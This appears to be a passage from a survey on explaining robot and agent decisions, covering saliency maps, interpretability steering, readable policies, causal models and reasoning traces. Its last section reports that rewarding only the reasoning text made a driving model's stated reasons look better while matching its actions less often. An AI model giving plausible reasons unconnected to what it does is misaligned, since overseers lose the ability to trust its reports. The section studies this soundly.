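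Policies add a further difficulty because they act over time. People watch the bright patch of a saliency map move around a video and infer what the system is trying to do. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 11 papers that used saliency maps to explain agents that learned to play video games. They found 46 claims about the agents' behaviour that rested on such maps, and only three came with additional evidence.

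Atrey and colleagues then tested some claims of this kind. In the game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a good strategy is to open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball gets behind it. The map was bright over the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. But when they moved the tunnel, the brightness did not reliably follow it, even when they moved the ball and paddle too.

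In a maze game called Amidar, the saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or set it to random values. The agent played worse in every case, to differing degrees, but the maps stayed nearly the same. The maps were therefore right to highlight the score, but they didn't show which changes to it would do the most damage. The measurements also showed no meaningful relationship between an enemy's distance and its brightness on the map, contrary to a third belief that nearby enemies looked brighter.

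These experiments used one kind of agent on two simple games, so they can't show how often a saliency map would mislead in a warehouse. The method is easier to apply there than the numerical results. Atrey and colleagues changed the game itself and let it draw a normal image, whereas blurring pixels creates an image the game could never produce. They also insist on claims that an experiment could refute. An engineer who sees a bright patch over the worker could predict that the robot will stop for people wherever they stand and whatever they wear. She could then test this with a person without a reflective vest, and with a vest hung on a post.

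### Changing a robot network from the inside

Since 2025, several groups have studied vision-language-action models by changing their internal activity, meaning the numbers that pass from layer to layer. This approach comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a network's parts produce its output. Its advantage over a saliency map is that researchers can check whether the robot's behaviour changes as they predicted.

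Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, started with individual units in the language part of the network. They write the output of one kind of layer as

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$$

where $f_i(x)$ is how active unit *i* is for the current input and $w_i$ is a fixed vector that the unit contributes. These vectors use the same coordinates as the network's final output, so a researcher can look up which words each one favours. Although the models had been trained to output only robot actions, many units still favoured recognisable groups of words. Häon and colleagues picked groups related to "slow", "fast", "low" or "high" and held $f_i$ at a fixed value while the model ran.

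In simulation, on ten tasks, activating the "fast" units produced movements 28% larger on average than activating the "slow" units did. The effect varied a lot between settings, from roughly none to more than double. On a real arm carrying a toy penguin to a basket, activating the "low" units produced the lowest paths, lower than adding the word to the instruction or activating random units did. Activating the "high" units made little difference. The speed test on the real arm was weaker evidence because the arm carried out only the unmodified commands, which Häon and colleagues compared with those the modified network would have given.

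Some units connected with "slow" can make a robot slower, but that doesn't show they caused it to slow down on a particular occasion. Häon and colleagues warn that a unit's meaning can shift between tasks, and that one group of units can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", which an investigator would want to tell apart.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, ask whether a policy responds to the object in front of it or repeats a movement towards where that object used to be. Their opening example is a policy that reliably puts a can of soup in a basket, but drops it on the floor when someone moves the basket five centimetres. To investigate, they recorded a policy's internal activity during one task and copied it into the part that generates movement while the policy was processing a different scene and instruction.

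With π0.5, the resulting movements resembled the recorded task more than the requested one 99.6% of the time, excluding near-ties. A random change of the same strength did not have this effect. For two of the other models, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5, the figures were only 52.1% and 57.0%, so the result depends heavily on how a model is built.

Grant and colleagues repeated this with π0.5 on a real arm. Copying in the recorded activity made the arm perform the recorded task in all 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. When they moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials, even if nothing was there to grasp.

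Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy's movements are tied to fixed positions in the workspace. The evidence for this seems mixed, because without the copied activity the same arm went to the object's new position. Any arm has to turn "the block" into a location at some step, and the activity may have been copied after that step. Better evidence for memorised positions comes from other researchers' tests, which they cite. Slightly moving the objects cut two models' success on a set of simulated tasks to zero, and π0.5's to at most 38%.

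Their experiments with instructions distinguish the information a network contains from the information it uses. Using the activity in the later layers, a simple classifier could identify the type of instruction the model had received with over 99% accuracy. Yet one model, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded in 96% of attempts at one group of tasks with no instruction, apparently because the scene made the task obvious. Another model, π0.5, was told *not* to do a task and did it in 29 of 30 attempts. Similarly, finding a representation of "worker" in a robot's network would not show that the robot stops for workers.

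Researchers also use sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a policy's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set, in the hope that each feature has a clear meaning. *RoboIRS* (2026) describes work by Swann and colleagues that used such features to distinguish movements that carry over to new tasks from movements memorised in a single episode. This distinction could help explain why a robot behaved unexpectedly.

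Grant and colleagues trained over 520 sparse autoencoders and found two problems. One version reproduced more than 95% of the variation in π0.5's activity, but when they ran the robot on the reproduction, its success rate dropped from 89.9% to 3.3%. The missing few per cent evidently included what the robot needed to distinguish one stage of a task from the next. Switching off single features made no difference for 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task, depending on the model, probably because several features carried the same information. In two models, however, it often stopped the policy from working at all. Engineers can learn little from either outcome about what the feature did.

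This research is at an early stage. In October 2026, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) was still investigating where two such models process changes in wording, and its authors knew of no earlier systematic study of the question. The methods also require access to the model's weights, as *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (2025) acknowledges of its own technique, so an accident investigator would need the manufacturer's cooperation. To examine why a robot stopped on a past occasion, the investigator would also need the exact inputs and, if the model generates movements from random numbers, those numbers.

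### Policies that people can read

The alternative is a policy that needs no separate explanation. Engineers have always written control programs by hand, but a computer can also search for one. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) did this for a simulated racing car. Here is a rule their software found for the accelerator:

$$u = 3.97\,(\tau - r_t) + 0.01 \sum_k (\tau - r_k) + 48.79\,(r_{t-1} - r_t)$$

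Here *r* is the engine speed and τ is its target, which is 0.44 on the simulator's scale when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track and 0.40 otherwise. The three terms respond to the current error, the sum of recent errors and the latest change, a standard design in control engineering. The rule uses two of the car's 29 sensors.

If the car eases off as it drifts from the middle, an engineer can point to the drop in τ. This explanation is faithful because the rule itself controls the car. It doesn't explain why the numbers are 0.44 and 48.79, beyond the fact that they worked.

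Engineers begin the search by writing a sketch that specifies the program's general form and leaves the numbers and conditions open. Searching by testing programs directly on the track works badly because a small edit can change the result erratically. Verma and colleagues therefore train a neural network to drive first, then look for a program that imitates it. In each round, the software generates programs similar to the current one and keeps the one whose outputs are closest to the network's on a set of recorded situations. It also lets the current program drive and adds the situations it encounters to the set. A half-finished program might steer towards a wall, which the network never does, so the original recordings would not cover that case. The search stops when the car's results no longer improve.

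Verma and colleagues report that the finished programs could complete a lap but did not perform as well as the network. However, the programs drove more smoothly than the network, tolerated more sensor noise and adapted more easily to tracks not used in training.

Decision trees are another readable form. A tree asks a series of questions, such as "is the worker closer than 2 m?", and each final branch is an action. VIPER, a method that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) present in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, extracts a tree from a trained network as follows:

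1. Run the current policy, which is the network itself in the first round, and record the states it reaches.
2. Look up what the network would do in each of those states, and add the answers to a growing dataset.
3. Draw a new sample from the dataset in which states count for more if a wrong action there would be costly.
4. Train a decision tree on this sample, and start the next round with the tree in control.
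5. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that performed best.

The weight in the third step is

$$\tilde{\ell}(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where *V(s)* is the total reward the network can expect from state *s*, and *Q(s,a)* is the total if it first takes action *a*. In an empty aisle it hardly matters whether a robot slows down a little, so the weight is small. With a worker 1.5 m ahead, the worst action is disastrous and the weight is large. Without the weights, the tree would spend many of its branches on copying the network in situations where nothing is at stake. Bastani and colleagues report that their trees are about a tenth of the size of those from an earlier method that lacks this step.

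Bastani and colleagues' tree matched the network's performance perfectly on all three test problems: the video game Pong, a simpler version of Pong, and balancing a pole on a moving cart. They could also prove properties of the trees that would be very hard to prove about a network. For the simplified Pong, their software first found a situation in which the tree would lose. After they made the paddle slightly longer, the software could prove that the tree never loses, assuming the ball keeps a minimum vertical speed.

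How readable such a tree is depends on who needs to read it. Bastani and colleagues kept theirs below 1,000 nodes. If a tree of that size were evenly balanced, each decision would take about nine questions, which an investigator looking into a single stop could easily follow. A regulator who wants to know how the robot behaves in general would have to read about 500 final branches. Sado and colleagues call a model transparent if a person can explain how a specific input leads to a specific output. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets the stricter standard that people should be able to do the computation themselves, and argues that deep VIPER trees don't meet it. Smaller trees may be possible, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER doesn't achieve the best balance of size and performance.

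VIPER also works only when the policy chooses from a fixed list of actions. It would suit a planner that picks between stopping, slowing and continuing, but not a robot arm that needs a precise speed for each joint.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black-box models. The paper is mainly about decisions such as bail and parole, but robots that move among people raise the same issue.

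She starts from the claim that, if a model's mistakes can seriously harm someone, the people responsible for it need to understand how it reaches its decisions. A manufacturer could fairly reply that extensive testing can show a machine to be safe even if nobody understands it, as with some medicines, but that doesn't help an investigator who has to find out what went wrong in one case.

Rudin then argues that a separate explanation can never be completely faithful, because if it agreed with the model in every case, it would be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. Lundberg and Lee also start from the idea that a simple model is its own best explanation, but conclude that complex models need a simpler approximation. Rudin is right about explanations that summarise a whole model, but an explanation can be partial without being false. In the warehouse example, the statement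 "Without the forklift, the stop score would have been 0.7" is exactly true of the policy, though it covers only one scene.

She also claims that such explanations mislead people in practice. A saliency map can show which region mattered without showing how the network used it. In her example, a picture of a husky has almost the same map for the correct label as for the label "flute". The findings by Adebayo and colleagues and by Atrey and colleagues support her on this point.

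According to Rudin, a readable model avoids the problem because its explanation is the calculation it performs. That is true of a VIPER tree if the tree controls the robot. If the network stays in control and engineers only use the tree to describe it, the tree is a post hoc explanation and can be wrong in the same ways as others.

The remaining premise is that readable models need not perform worse. Rudin says this is often true when the data consist of a moderate number of meaningful variables, such as a person's age and number of previous arrests. She adds that when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Without this premise, she has shown only that readability is valuable, and people still have to decide how much performance to give up for it.

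### When the input is a camera image

The successes of VIPER and the racing programs are little evidence of how well these methods would work on robots that rely on cameras. Bastani and colleagues gave their Pong tree the positions of the ball and paddles rather than the screen image. They consider this reasonable for safety-critical systems, partly because proofs usually require the world to be described in such terms anyway. Verma and colleagues used sensor readings, although their racing simulator can supply a camera view.

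It is hard to see how either method could start from pixels. A tree that tests whether the pixel in row 88, column 312 is brighter than 0.4 would be easy to follow, but the test would have no stable meaning, because that pixel shows a worker's sleeve in one image and the floor in the next. In practice, a neural network first has to turn the image into a list of objects and positions. That network is the step most likely to confuse a reflection with an obstacle, and it remains as opaque as before, even if the tree is perfectly readable.

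Rudin answers this by pointing to image classifiers that recognise a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures, and that come close to the accuracy of ordinary networks. A person can look at the matching parts and judge whether the resemblance makes sense. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes a related classifier whose design makes the contribution of each image patch visible. The classifier's maps do change when its weights are randomised.

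These systems label photographs, which is very different from driving a robot through a warehouse. The network can also rate two patches as similar for a reason that a person wouldn't guess. So far, the premise that nothing is lost seems plausible for some image classification but unproven for policies that act on camera images.

The question matters because lost accuracy can also hurt people. If a readable detector missed twice as many workers as an opaque one, its owner would be accepting more accidents to understand them better. By contrast, the rule that decides what the robot does after detecting someone depends on a few named quantities, such as distance and collision risk, and Rudin's premise is most convincing for this kind of data. A manufacturer could make that rule readable and prove that the robot always stops when the detector reports a worker within 2 m, but it would still have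 to test how often the detector misses a worker.

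## Causes and counterfactuals of a robot's action

In the warehouse example, two policies had the same attributions, although one would have stopped for the worker alone and the other would have driven on. To tell them apart, an investigator has to work out what would have happened in a scene that never occurred. She needs a causal model to do this, and the accuracy of her answer is limited by the accuracy of that model.

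### A causal model of the stop

A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations that state how each variable depends on others. For the first of the two policies, let *W* be 1 if the worker is close and 0 if she isn't, and let *F* be 1 if the forklift is approaching. The stop score *S* and the stop itself, *B*, follow from these:

$$S = 0.1 + 0.6\,W + 0.5\,F - 0.4\,WF$$

$$B = 1 \text{ if } S > 0.5, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

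The threshold here is 0.5, but the earlier 0.55 would give the same results. Circumstances outside the model, such as the shift rota and the driver's route, determine *W* and *F*.

The equations work in one direction only. To find out what removing the worker would do, the investigator replaces the equation for *W* with *W* = 0, keeps the others and solves them again. This is an intervention, usually written *do*(*W* = 0). If she forces *B* to 0 instead, for example by overriding the brakes, *W* stays the same, because braking has no effect on whether the worker is there.

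Marfil and colleagues give the notation for Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning. Association, $P(y \mid x)$, is the probability of *y* given an observation of *x*. An example is the probability that a worker is nearby, given that the robot has stopped. The robot's logs are enough to estimate this.

The interventional probability $P(y \mid do(x))$ is the probability of *y* if someone makes *x* happen, such as the probability that a robot stops if a worker walks into the aisle. The robot's logs can be misleading here because workers and forklifts might both turn up whenever a lorry arrives. A robot that reacts only to forklifts would then still stop more often when workers are around. An engineer could discover this by putting a dummy in an otherwise empty aisle.

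At the counterfactual level, $P(y_x \mid x', y')$ is the probability that *y* would have occurred if *x* had, given that *x′* and *y′* actually occurred. The robot stopped with the worker there, and the investigator wants to know whether it would have stopped if the worker had been absent. If forklifts are rare, keeping workers out of the aisle will usually let the robot drive on, but on this occasion a forklift was coming. The investigator therefore first uses the record to establish the circumstances, then changes *W* to 0 and solves the equations.

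### When either hazard was enough

Under the law's standard "but for" test, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. In the warehouse, removing either hazard alone leaves the score above 0.5, so the robot still stops. By this test, neither hazard caused the stop, but removing both lowers the score to 0.1, and the robot drives on. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined.

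Halpern and Pearl published a definition of actual cause in 2001 that deals with such cases, and Halpern (2015) simplified it in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. Both versions have three conditions:

1. The cause and the outcome both actually happened.
2. There is some setting of other variables under which changing the cause would have prevented the outcome.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous.

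The second condition does most of the work. In symbols, *X* = *x* can be a cause of the outcome φ only if

$$(M, u) \models [X \leftarrow x',\; V \leftarrow v]\;\neg\varphi$$

which means that in model *M* and circumstances *u*, φ does not happen if someone changes *X* to *x′* and sets the other variables *V* to *v*. In the original definition, *v* can include values that never occurred. To prevent abuse of this freedom, the outcome must still happen under that setting when *X* keeps its actual value, even if any of the remaining variables are back at their actual values too. In the modified definition, *v* can contain only actual values.

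Under the original definition, the investigator may imagine that the forklift is absent. The robot then stops if the worker is there and drives on if she isn't, so the worker is a cause. The forklift is a cause by the same reasoning. Under the modified definition, the forklift has to stay, so the robot still stops when the worker is removed. Only removing both prevents the stop, so the two together are the cause, and each is part of it. Halpern's example is a forest fire after a lightning strike and a dropped match, either of which would have started it alone.

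The order of events can change which of them counts as a cause. Suppose the robot's program checks for workers first, and checks for forklifts only if it finds nobody. When both hazards are present, the worker check is positive and the forklift check never runs. An investigator using the modified definition can hold "the forklift check was positive" at its actual value, which is false. If she then removes the worker, the robot doesn't stop. The worker is therefore a cause and the forklift isn't, even though the forklift would have stopped the robot a moment later if the worker had been absent.

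| How the robot decides | "But for" test | Original definition | Modified definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either hazard is enough | Neither | Each hazard | Both together |
| Both hazards are needed | Each hazard | Each hazard | Each hazard |
| Checks for workers first | Neither | The worker | The worker |

The modified definition helps an investigator because it distinguishes the first two rows, which call for different repairs. If both hazards were needed to stop the robot, it would have kept driving towards a worker who was the only hazard.

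The choice of variables also affects the result, even if the robot behaves identically. Suppose the model includes separate codes for "worker only", "forklift only" and "both", and the stop depends on these codes. With the first two held at their actual value of zero, removing the worker switches off "both", so the robot doesn't stop. The worker is therefore a cause by herself, even under the modified definition, and by the same reasoning so is the forklift. If the model instead has only one extra code, "forklift without worker", the worker is the only cause and the forklift isn't part of any cause.

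Halpern considers this a strength, because the variables show which distinctions people care about. It is less reassuring after an accident if the investigator takes her variables from the robot's log, which the manufacturer probably designed. Halpern also concedes that he knows of no convincing way to prove that any definition of cause is correct.

Even after the variables are chosen, the equations can conflict with common sense. Suppose a robot slows down at a corner, nobody steps out, and there is no collision. Under the original definition, slowing down caused the safe outcome, because without it there would have been a collision if someone had stepped out. A manufacturer could then claim that its robot prevented an accident at every such corner. Halpern (2008) argues in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* that a definition also needs information about what normally happens.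 The modified definition avoids some of these problems without that information. Under it, slowing down is only part of a cause, together with the fact that nobody stepped out.

### Searching a behaviour tree for counterfactuals

The equations for the stop are invented, but for some robots, software can derive such equations from the control program. Many robots use a behaviour tree, a branching structure of conditions and actions. At regular intervals the software sends a signal called a tick through the tree, starting at the root and moving left to right. Each condition or action returns success or failure, and an action can also return "running". A sequence node continues through its branches as long as they succeed, and a fallback node continues as long as they fail.

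Earlier methods could answer "why are you doing this?" by naming the branch that an action belongs to. Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, answer questions of the form "why A and not B?", including questions about things the robot didn't do. Their method works as follows:

1. While the robot runs, the software records every change in the state variables, such as a distance or a battery level, and the result of every node that runs.
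2. It creates a causal model with two variables for each node, one for whether the node ran and one for its result. Action nodes get a third variable for the action they chose. The rules of the tree determine how these variables affect one another.
3. Engineers specify which state variables each condition and action reads or changes, and how the state variables affect one another. A variable that can change during a tick gets a separate copy for each stage, so the distance before braking and the distance after it can't form a causal loop.
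4. When someone asks a question, the software restores the recorded values for that moment and ignores every variable that couldn't have influenced the event.
5. It changes the remaining variables one at a time, trying every alternative value, and recomputes what the tree would have done. For this it can run the robot's own code with the altered inputs. It divides continuous variables into ranges.
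6. If no single change turns A into B, it tries pairs, then larger sets up to a limit. It stops at the smallest number of changes that works and returns all the explanations of that size.

In one of the paper's examples, a robot leads a memory exercise in which people repeat a sequence of symbols. A caregiver asks why the robot ended the exercise instead of repeating the sequence. The answer is that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and the robot would have repeated the sequence if the level had been 0.7 or lower. The caregiver can then ask why the level was 0.8 and trace the causes back through earlier ticks.

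A warehouse example shows how the search handles overdetermination. Suppose the first branch of the tree runs a hazard check and stops the robot if the check succeeds, while the second branch drives on. The hazard check is a fallback node that checks for a worker and, if there is none, for a forklift. In this case, both are present. If the operator asks why the robot didn't drive on, the search finds single changes inside the tree and stops there, so its answers include "because the hazard check succeeded". She then has to ask why the check succeeded. No single change would have made it fail, so the search moves on to pairs, one of which is the worker and the forklift.

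This is useful to the operator, who learns that removing the worker alone would not have helped. But the program never checked for the forklift, and Halpern's modified definition would identify the worker as the cause. The search misses this because it only tries changed values and never holds a variable at its actual value.

Love and colleagues tested whether the search could find a cause they had planted. They ran a behaviour tree, changed one variable in the starting state, ran the tree again and found the first point where the two runs differed. They then used the search to explain why the second run had differed and checked whether the changed variable was among the explanations.

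The search was tested in 1,800 comparisons on 450 combinations of randomly generated trees and environments. In 1,113 of these, changing a variable made no difference to the robot's behaviour. In the other 687, the search always found the changed variable, and never took longer than 0.4 seconds. A simulation of the memory exercise used a tree with 33 nodes and 26 state variables, and changed one trait of the user at a time, such as attention or memory. Behaviour differed in 196 of 200 comparisons, and the search found the changed variable in all 196, in about half a second on average.

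The perfect score is good evidence that the software works as intended, but not that engineers could write an equally accurate model of a real user. The causal model contained the same rules as the simulation, and the search tries every change to a single variable. If changing one variable altered the behaviour, changing it back should normally restore it, so the search ought to find that variable. The scoring was also lenient, because a result counted as a success even if the changed variable was one of many. The memory exercise produced about ten explanations per question on average and 37 at most, too many for a caregiver to read.

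For comparison, Love and colleagues gave two language models the same information, including the recorded events, and asked them for explanations. Phi-4 found the changed variable in 6% or 20% of runs, depending on the prompt, and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 found it in 45% or 53%. In most of its runs, Phi-4 also cited variables that didn't exist. Both models are small, so stronger ones would probably do better, but only the search tests each explanation on the causal model.

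The method requires the tree and its surroundings to be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same result. Love and colleagues ensured this in their simulation by fixing the random numbers, but in a real warehouse, sensor noise might make the worker check succeed on one tick and fail on the next. Love and colleagues have not yet tested the explanations on people.

### Agents trained by reinforcement learning

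A neural network trained by reinforcement learning has no tree to convert into a causal model. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) instead models how the agent's actions affect its surroundings. Its main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players construct buildings, train armies and attack each other.

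The researchers drew the causal graph by hand. It has nine variables, such as the number of supply depots and the number of enemy units destroyed, and each arrow belongs to one of four actions. For example, building a supply depot affects the number of depots, which affects the size of the army and eventually the enemy's losses. As the agent trains, regression on its recorded experience estimates the strength of these effects.

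Suppose a user asks why the agent built a supply depot rather than barracks. The software follows the arrows from the depot to the goal and simulates the conditions under which barracks would have been the better choice. In the paper's example, the agent has one depot and would have needed three for barracks to be the better choice. The explanation is that more depots were desirable because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. To keep the explanation short, the software includes only the beginning and end of a causal chain.

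Madumal and colleagues tested the model by using it to predict the agent's next action. The predictions were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II, but at most 56.9% for a simulated walking robot. Like VIPER, the method is poorly suited to continuous actions such as joint speeds.

They then divided 120 people into four groups. One group saw only clips of the game, another learned which variables each action was likely to increase, and the other two received causal explanations, one with more detailed graphs. Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next, scoring two points for a correct answer and one for "I don't know". The average scores out of 16 were 8.53 without explanations, 8.97 with the relevant variables, 10.20 with the detailed causal explanations and 10.90 with the simpler ones. Only the group with the simpler causal explanations scored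 significantly higher than the two groups without causal explanations.

An improvement of about two points is worthwhile, especially since answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8. But it doesn't show that the explanations gave the agent's reasons, because the causal graph describes what actions achieve in the game, not how the network chooses them. Participants may just have learned how the game works and assumed that a competent agent would play sensibly. If the agent had built the depot because of a quirk in its training, the explanation would probably have been much the same.

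In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) object to the hand-drawn graph and learn one from recordings of trained agents, though experts still choose the variables. For each pair, the software estimates how changing one variable would affect the other with the rest held constant, and draws an arrow if nearly all the estimates have the same sign. In four simulated environments, the resulting models predicted the agents' actions with 86.0% to 91.4% accuracy. Ordinary decision trees had an accuracy of 80.3% to 94.1% and were better in the simplest environment, so a model can predict an agent well without any causal structure.

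In one study, eight experienced strategy game players predicted what would happen next in a simple strategy game. They got 8 out of 8 questions right with the causal models, and 4 out of 8 with SHAP values and the option of looking back at earlier moments. Zhang and colleagues consider this result only suggestive.

When the graph is learned from recordings, events that tend to occur at the same stage of a game can look like causes of each other, because the agents acted as they had been trained to. Zhang and colleagues added elapsed time as a variable to reduce this error, but the method still relies on the assumption that the variables include everything relevant. They say the graphs stand in for the policy's behaviour but don't recover its internal reasoning.

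### Why a task failed

Experimenters can deal with hidden common causes by choosing the conditions at random. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022) used this approach in *Why did I fail?* to explain why a robot fails to stack one cube on another. They simulated 20,000 attempts and recorded whether the upper cube stayed on. For each attempt, they randomised the horizontal offset in two directions, the drop height and the cubes' colours.

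From these results, their software learned a Bayesian network, a graph in which the probability of each variable depends only on the variables with arrows pointing to it:

$$P(X_1, \dots, X_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(X_i \mid \text{parents of } X_i)$$

When the robot fails, the software starts from the actual conditions and changes one variable, then two, and so on, until the predicted probability of success exceeds a chosen threshold. The explanation is the difference between the actual conditions and those predicted to succeed. For example, it might be that the robot released the cube too high and too far to the right.

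Two real robots then made 180 attempts each, covering 36 combinations of offset and height. The network, trained only in simulation, was 70% accurate on these attempts. In a second task, where a robot dropped balls into plates, bowls and glasses, accuracy was 72%. Always predicting the more common outcome would be right at least half the time, so at these accuracies many explanations could be wrong.

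In a follow-up paper, *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks*, Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022) use the same kind of search before the robot acts and correct the action if the network predicts a failure. They report that this reduced errors by 97% with a single cube and prevented around 75% of errors with a stack of three, including cases in which a slightly misplaced first cube would have caused the third to fall. If an explanation attributes a failure to a cube's offset and reducing the offset prevents the failure, that is stronger evidence for the explanation than an accurate prediction, because the intervention tests the causal claim.

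Preventing future failures differs from explaining a particular one. *Towards a Causal Probabilistic Framework for Prediction, Action-Selection & Explanations* (2023) argues that these explanations may diverge from true counterfactuals when chance strongly influences the outcome. Suppose a cube was 1 cm off centre but fell because the gripper slipped. The search would find that centred cubes usually stay up and would identify the offset as the cause, even if this cube would have fallen anyway. Marfil and colleagues also classify the method as interventional rather than counterfactual. The network is fixed after training, so it would need retraining if the properties of the blocks changed.

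### A model of the decision and a model of the world

The main objection to all these methods is that their explanations are only as good as the causal model. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro assume that the learned graph is correct or that someone has corrected it by hand, and they note that data alone may not show which of two variables causes the other. In a warehouse, for example, people often walk up to a stopped robot to see what is wrong. If the log shows only that stops and nearby workers occur together, an algorithm could conclude that the workers caused the stops.

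Errors of omission are harder to notice. Love and colleagues show that if engineers leave an arrow out of the model, the search cannot find explanations that depend on it. The user still receives a list of causes and cannot tell that one is missing.

How serious the objection is depends on what the model describes. In the warehouse case, the worker's presence leads to a detection, the detection leads to a stop, and the stop may prevent a collision. The step from detection to stop takes place inside the robot, so engineers can inspect the program, delete the detection from its input and run it again. Even if a neural network makes the decision, they can rerun it on the recorded inputs without understanding how it works. If the network generates written reasoning before the robot acts, they can also alter that text and see whether the action changes.

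The other steps involve the outside world, which nobody can rerun. Whether the robot would have hit the worker if it had carried on depends on whether she would have stepped back. Whether the forklift would have hit the robot depends on the driver's reactions and the tyres' grip. An investigator has to learn these relationships from data, simulate them or assume them.

Many explanations combine the two kinds of model. In the memory exercise, the rule that ends the session when the user's frustration exceeds a certain level is part of the robot's program, and engineers can check it exactly. The claim that a shorter sequence would have kept the user calmer would come from a model of people. Madumal's graph consists mostly of relationships in the game, and Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro's network describes how cubes fall. An explanation would be easier to evaluate if it showed which of its causal links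 came from the robot's code and which came from assumptions about the world.

It is easy to confuse what a robot would do if a person were deleted from its input with what it would have done if the person had not been there. Suppose a robot stops in an aisle with a worker and a forklift ahead. If an engineer deletes the worker from the robot's input, it still stops because of the forklift. But if the driver had turned into the aisle only to collect a pallet from the worker, then without her the forklift would not have come either, and the robot would have driven on.

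## Whether a robot's stated reasoning produced its action

Some vision-language-action models generate a reasoning trace of one or more sentences, such as "a worker is close, so stop", before they produce a movement. The trace may play no part in the action, even though it comes first and gives the kind of plain-language cause people want from an explanation. Researchers can test this by changing the text and seeing whether the action changes.

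### How models learn to write reasons

Language models often do better on hard problems if they first write out intermediate steps, which is called chain-of-thought. Zawalski and colleagues adapted this to robots as "embodied chain-of-thought", training a policy to reason in text before acting. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Zawalski's group in which the robot continued from text rewritten to reflect a person's feedback. Success on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%. Some later models use predicted images or internal numbers as the intermediate step, but text is the only one of these that a person can read and rewrite.

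NVIDIA applied the idea to driving. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the company criticises the written reasons in earlier driving datasets. Some were vague ("be cautious") or superficial ("sunny weather"). Others cited events that were still in the future when the driver acted, because the annotators had watched the whole video. For its own data, which it calls Chain of Causation, NVIDIA uses this procedure:

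1. It selects clips in which the car makes a clear decision, and marks a moment in each, usually half a second before the car's behaviour changes.
2. An annotator watches the two seconds before that moment and notes anything that might influence the car, such as a stopped lorry or a red light.
3. The annotator then watches the next six seconds and picks the car's first decision from a fixed list, with seven options for speed and eight for steering.
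4. The annotator writes a short explanation that links the decision to the factors from step 2.

The dataset contains 700,000 video segments. People verify roughly a tenth of the data, and models such as GPT-5 label the rest. To check these labels, NVIDIA had GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about them, and its answers matched people's 92% of the time.

Each label is an onlooker's inference about why the driver acted, regardless of who writes it. A model trained on such labels learns to write the reason an observer would give for a manoeuvre. Its reasons are therefore plausible, but the labels contain no information about how the model itself will choose a path.

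When Alpamayo-R1 drives, it processes the camera images and the car's recent motion and writes about 40 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning. A separate action network then starts with random numbers and refines them into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, which describe the next 6.4 seconds of driving. While it does this, it has access to the main network's internal activity for the images, the motion and the text. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, a paper led by researchers at Stanford, writes this kind of arrangement as

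$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = \pi(z \mid o)\;\pi(a \mid z, o)$$

where *o* is what the model observes, *z* is the trace and *a* is the planned path. Because *o* appears in the last factor next to *z*, the action network can use the text, but it can also ignore the text and rely on the images.

### Rewarding good reasons and matching actions

Alpamayo-R1 first learns by imitating the labelled examples, then trains by reinforcement learning with three rewards. The first is a grade from 0 to 5, which a language model gives after comparing the written reasoning with the label. For the second, a rule-based program translates the planned path into simple motions, such as "steer left". The reward is 1 if these match the written decision in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. The third favours paths that are smooth, free of collisions and close to the human driver's.

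NVIDIA tested combinations of these rewards on a small version of the model, with half a billion parameters:

| Training | Grade of the text | Text matches path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for the text | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Plus rewards for text and match | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Plus rewards for text, match and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

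When training rewarded only the text, the model gave better reasons, but they matched the car's behaviour less often. Anyone judging the model by its explanations would have thought it had become more transparent.

The second reward fixed the mismatch between the text and the path. But the score is the same whether the path now follows the text or the text now describes the path the model would have chosen anyway.

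### Useful, consistent and faithful

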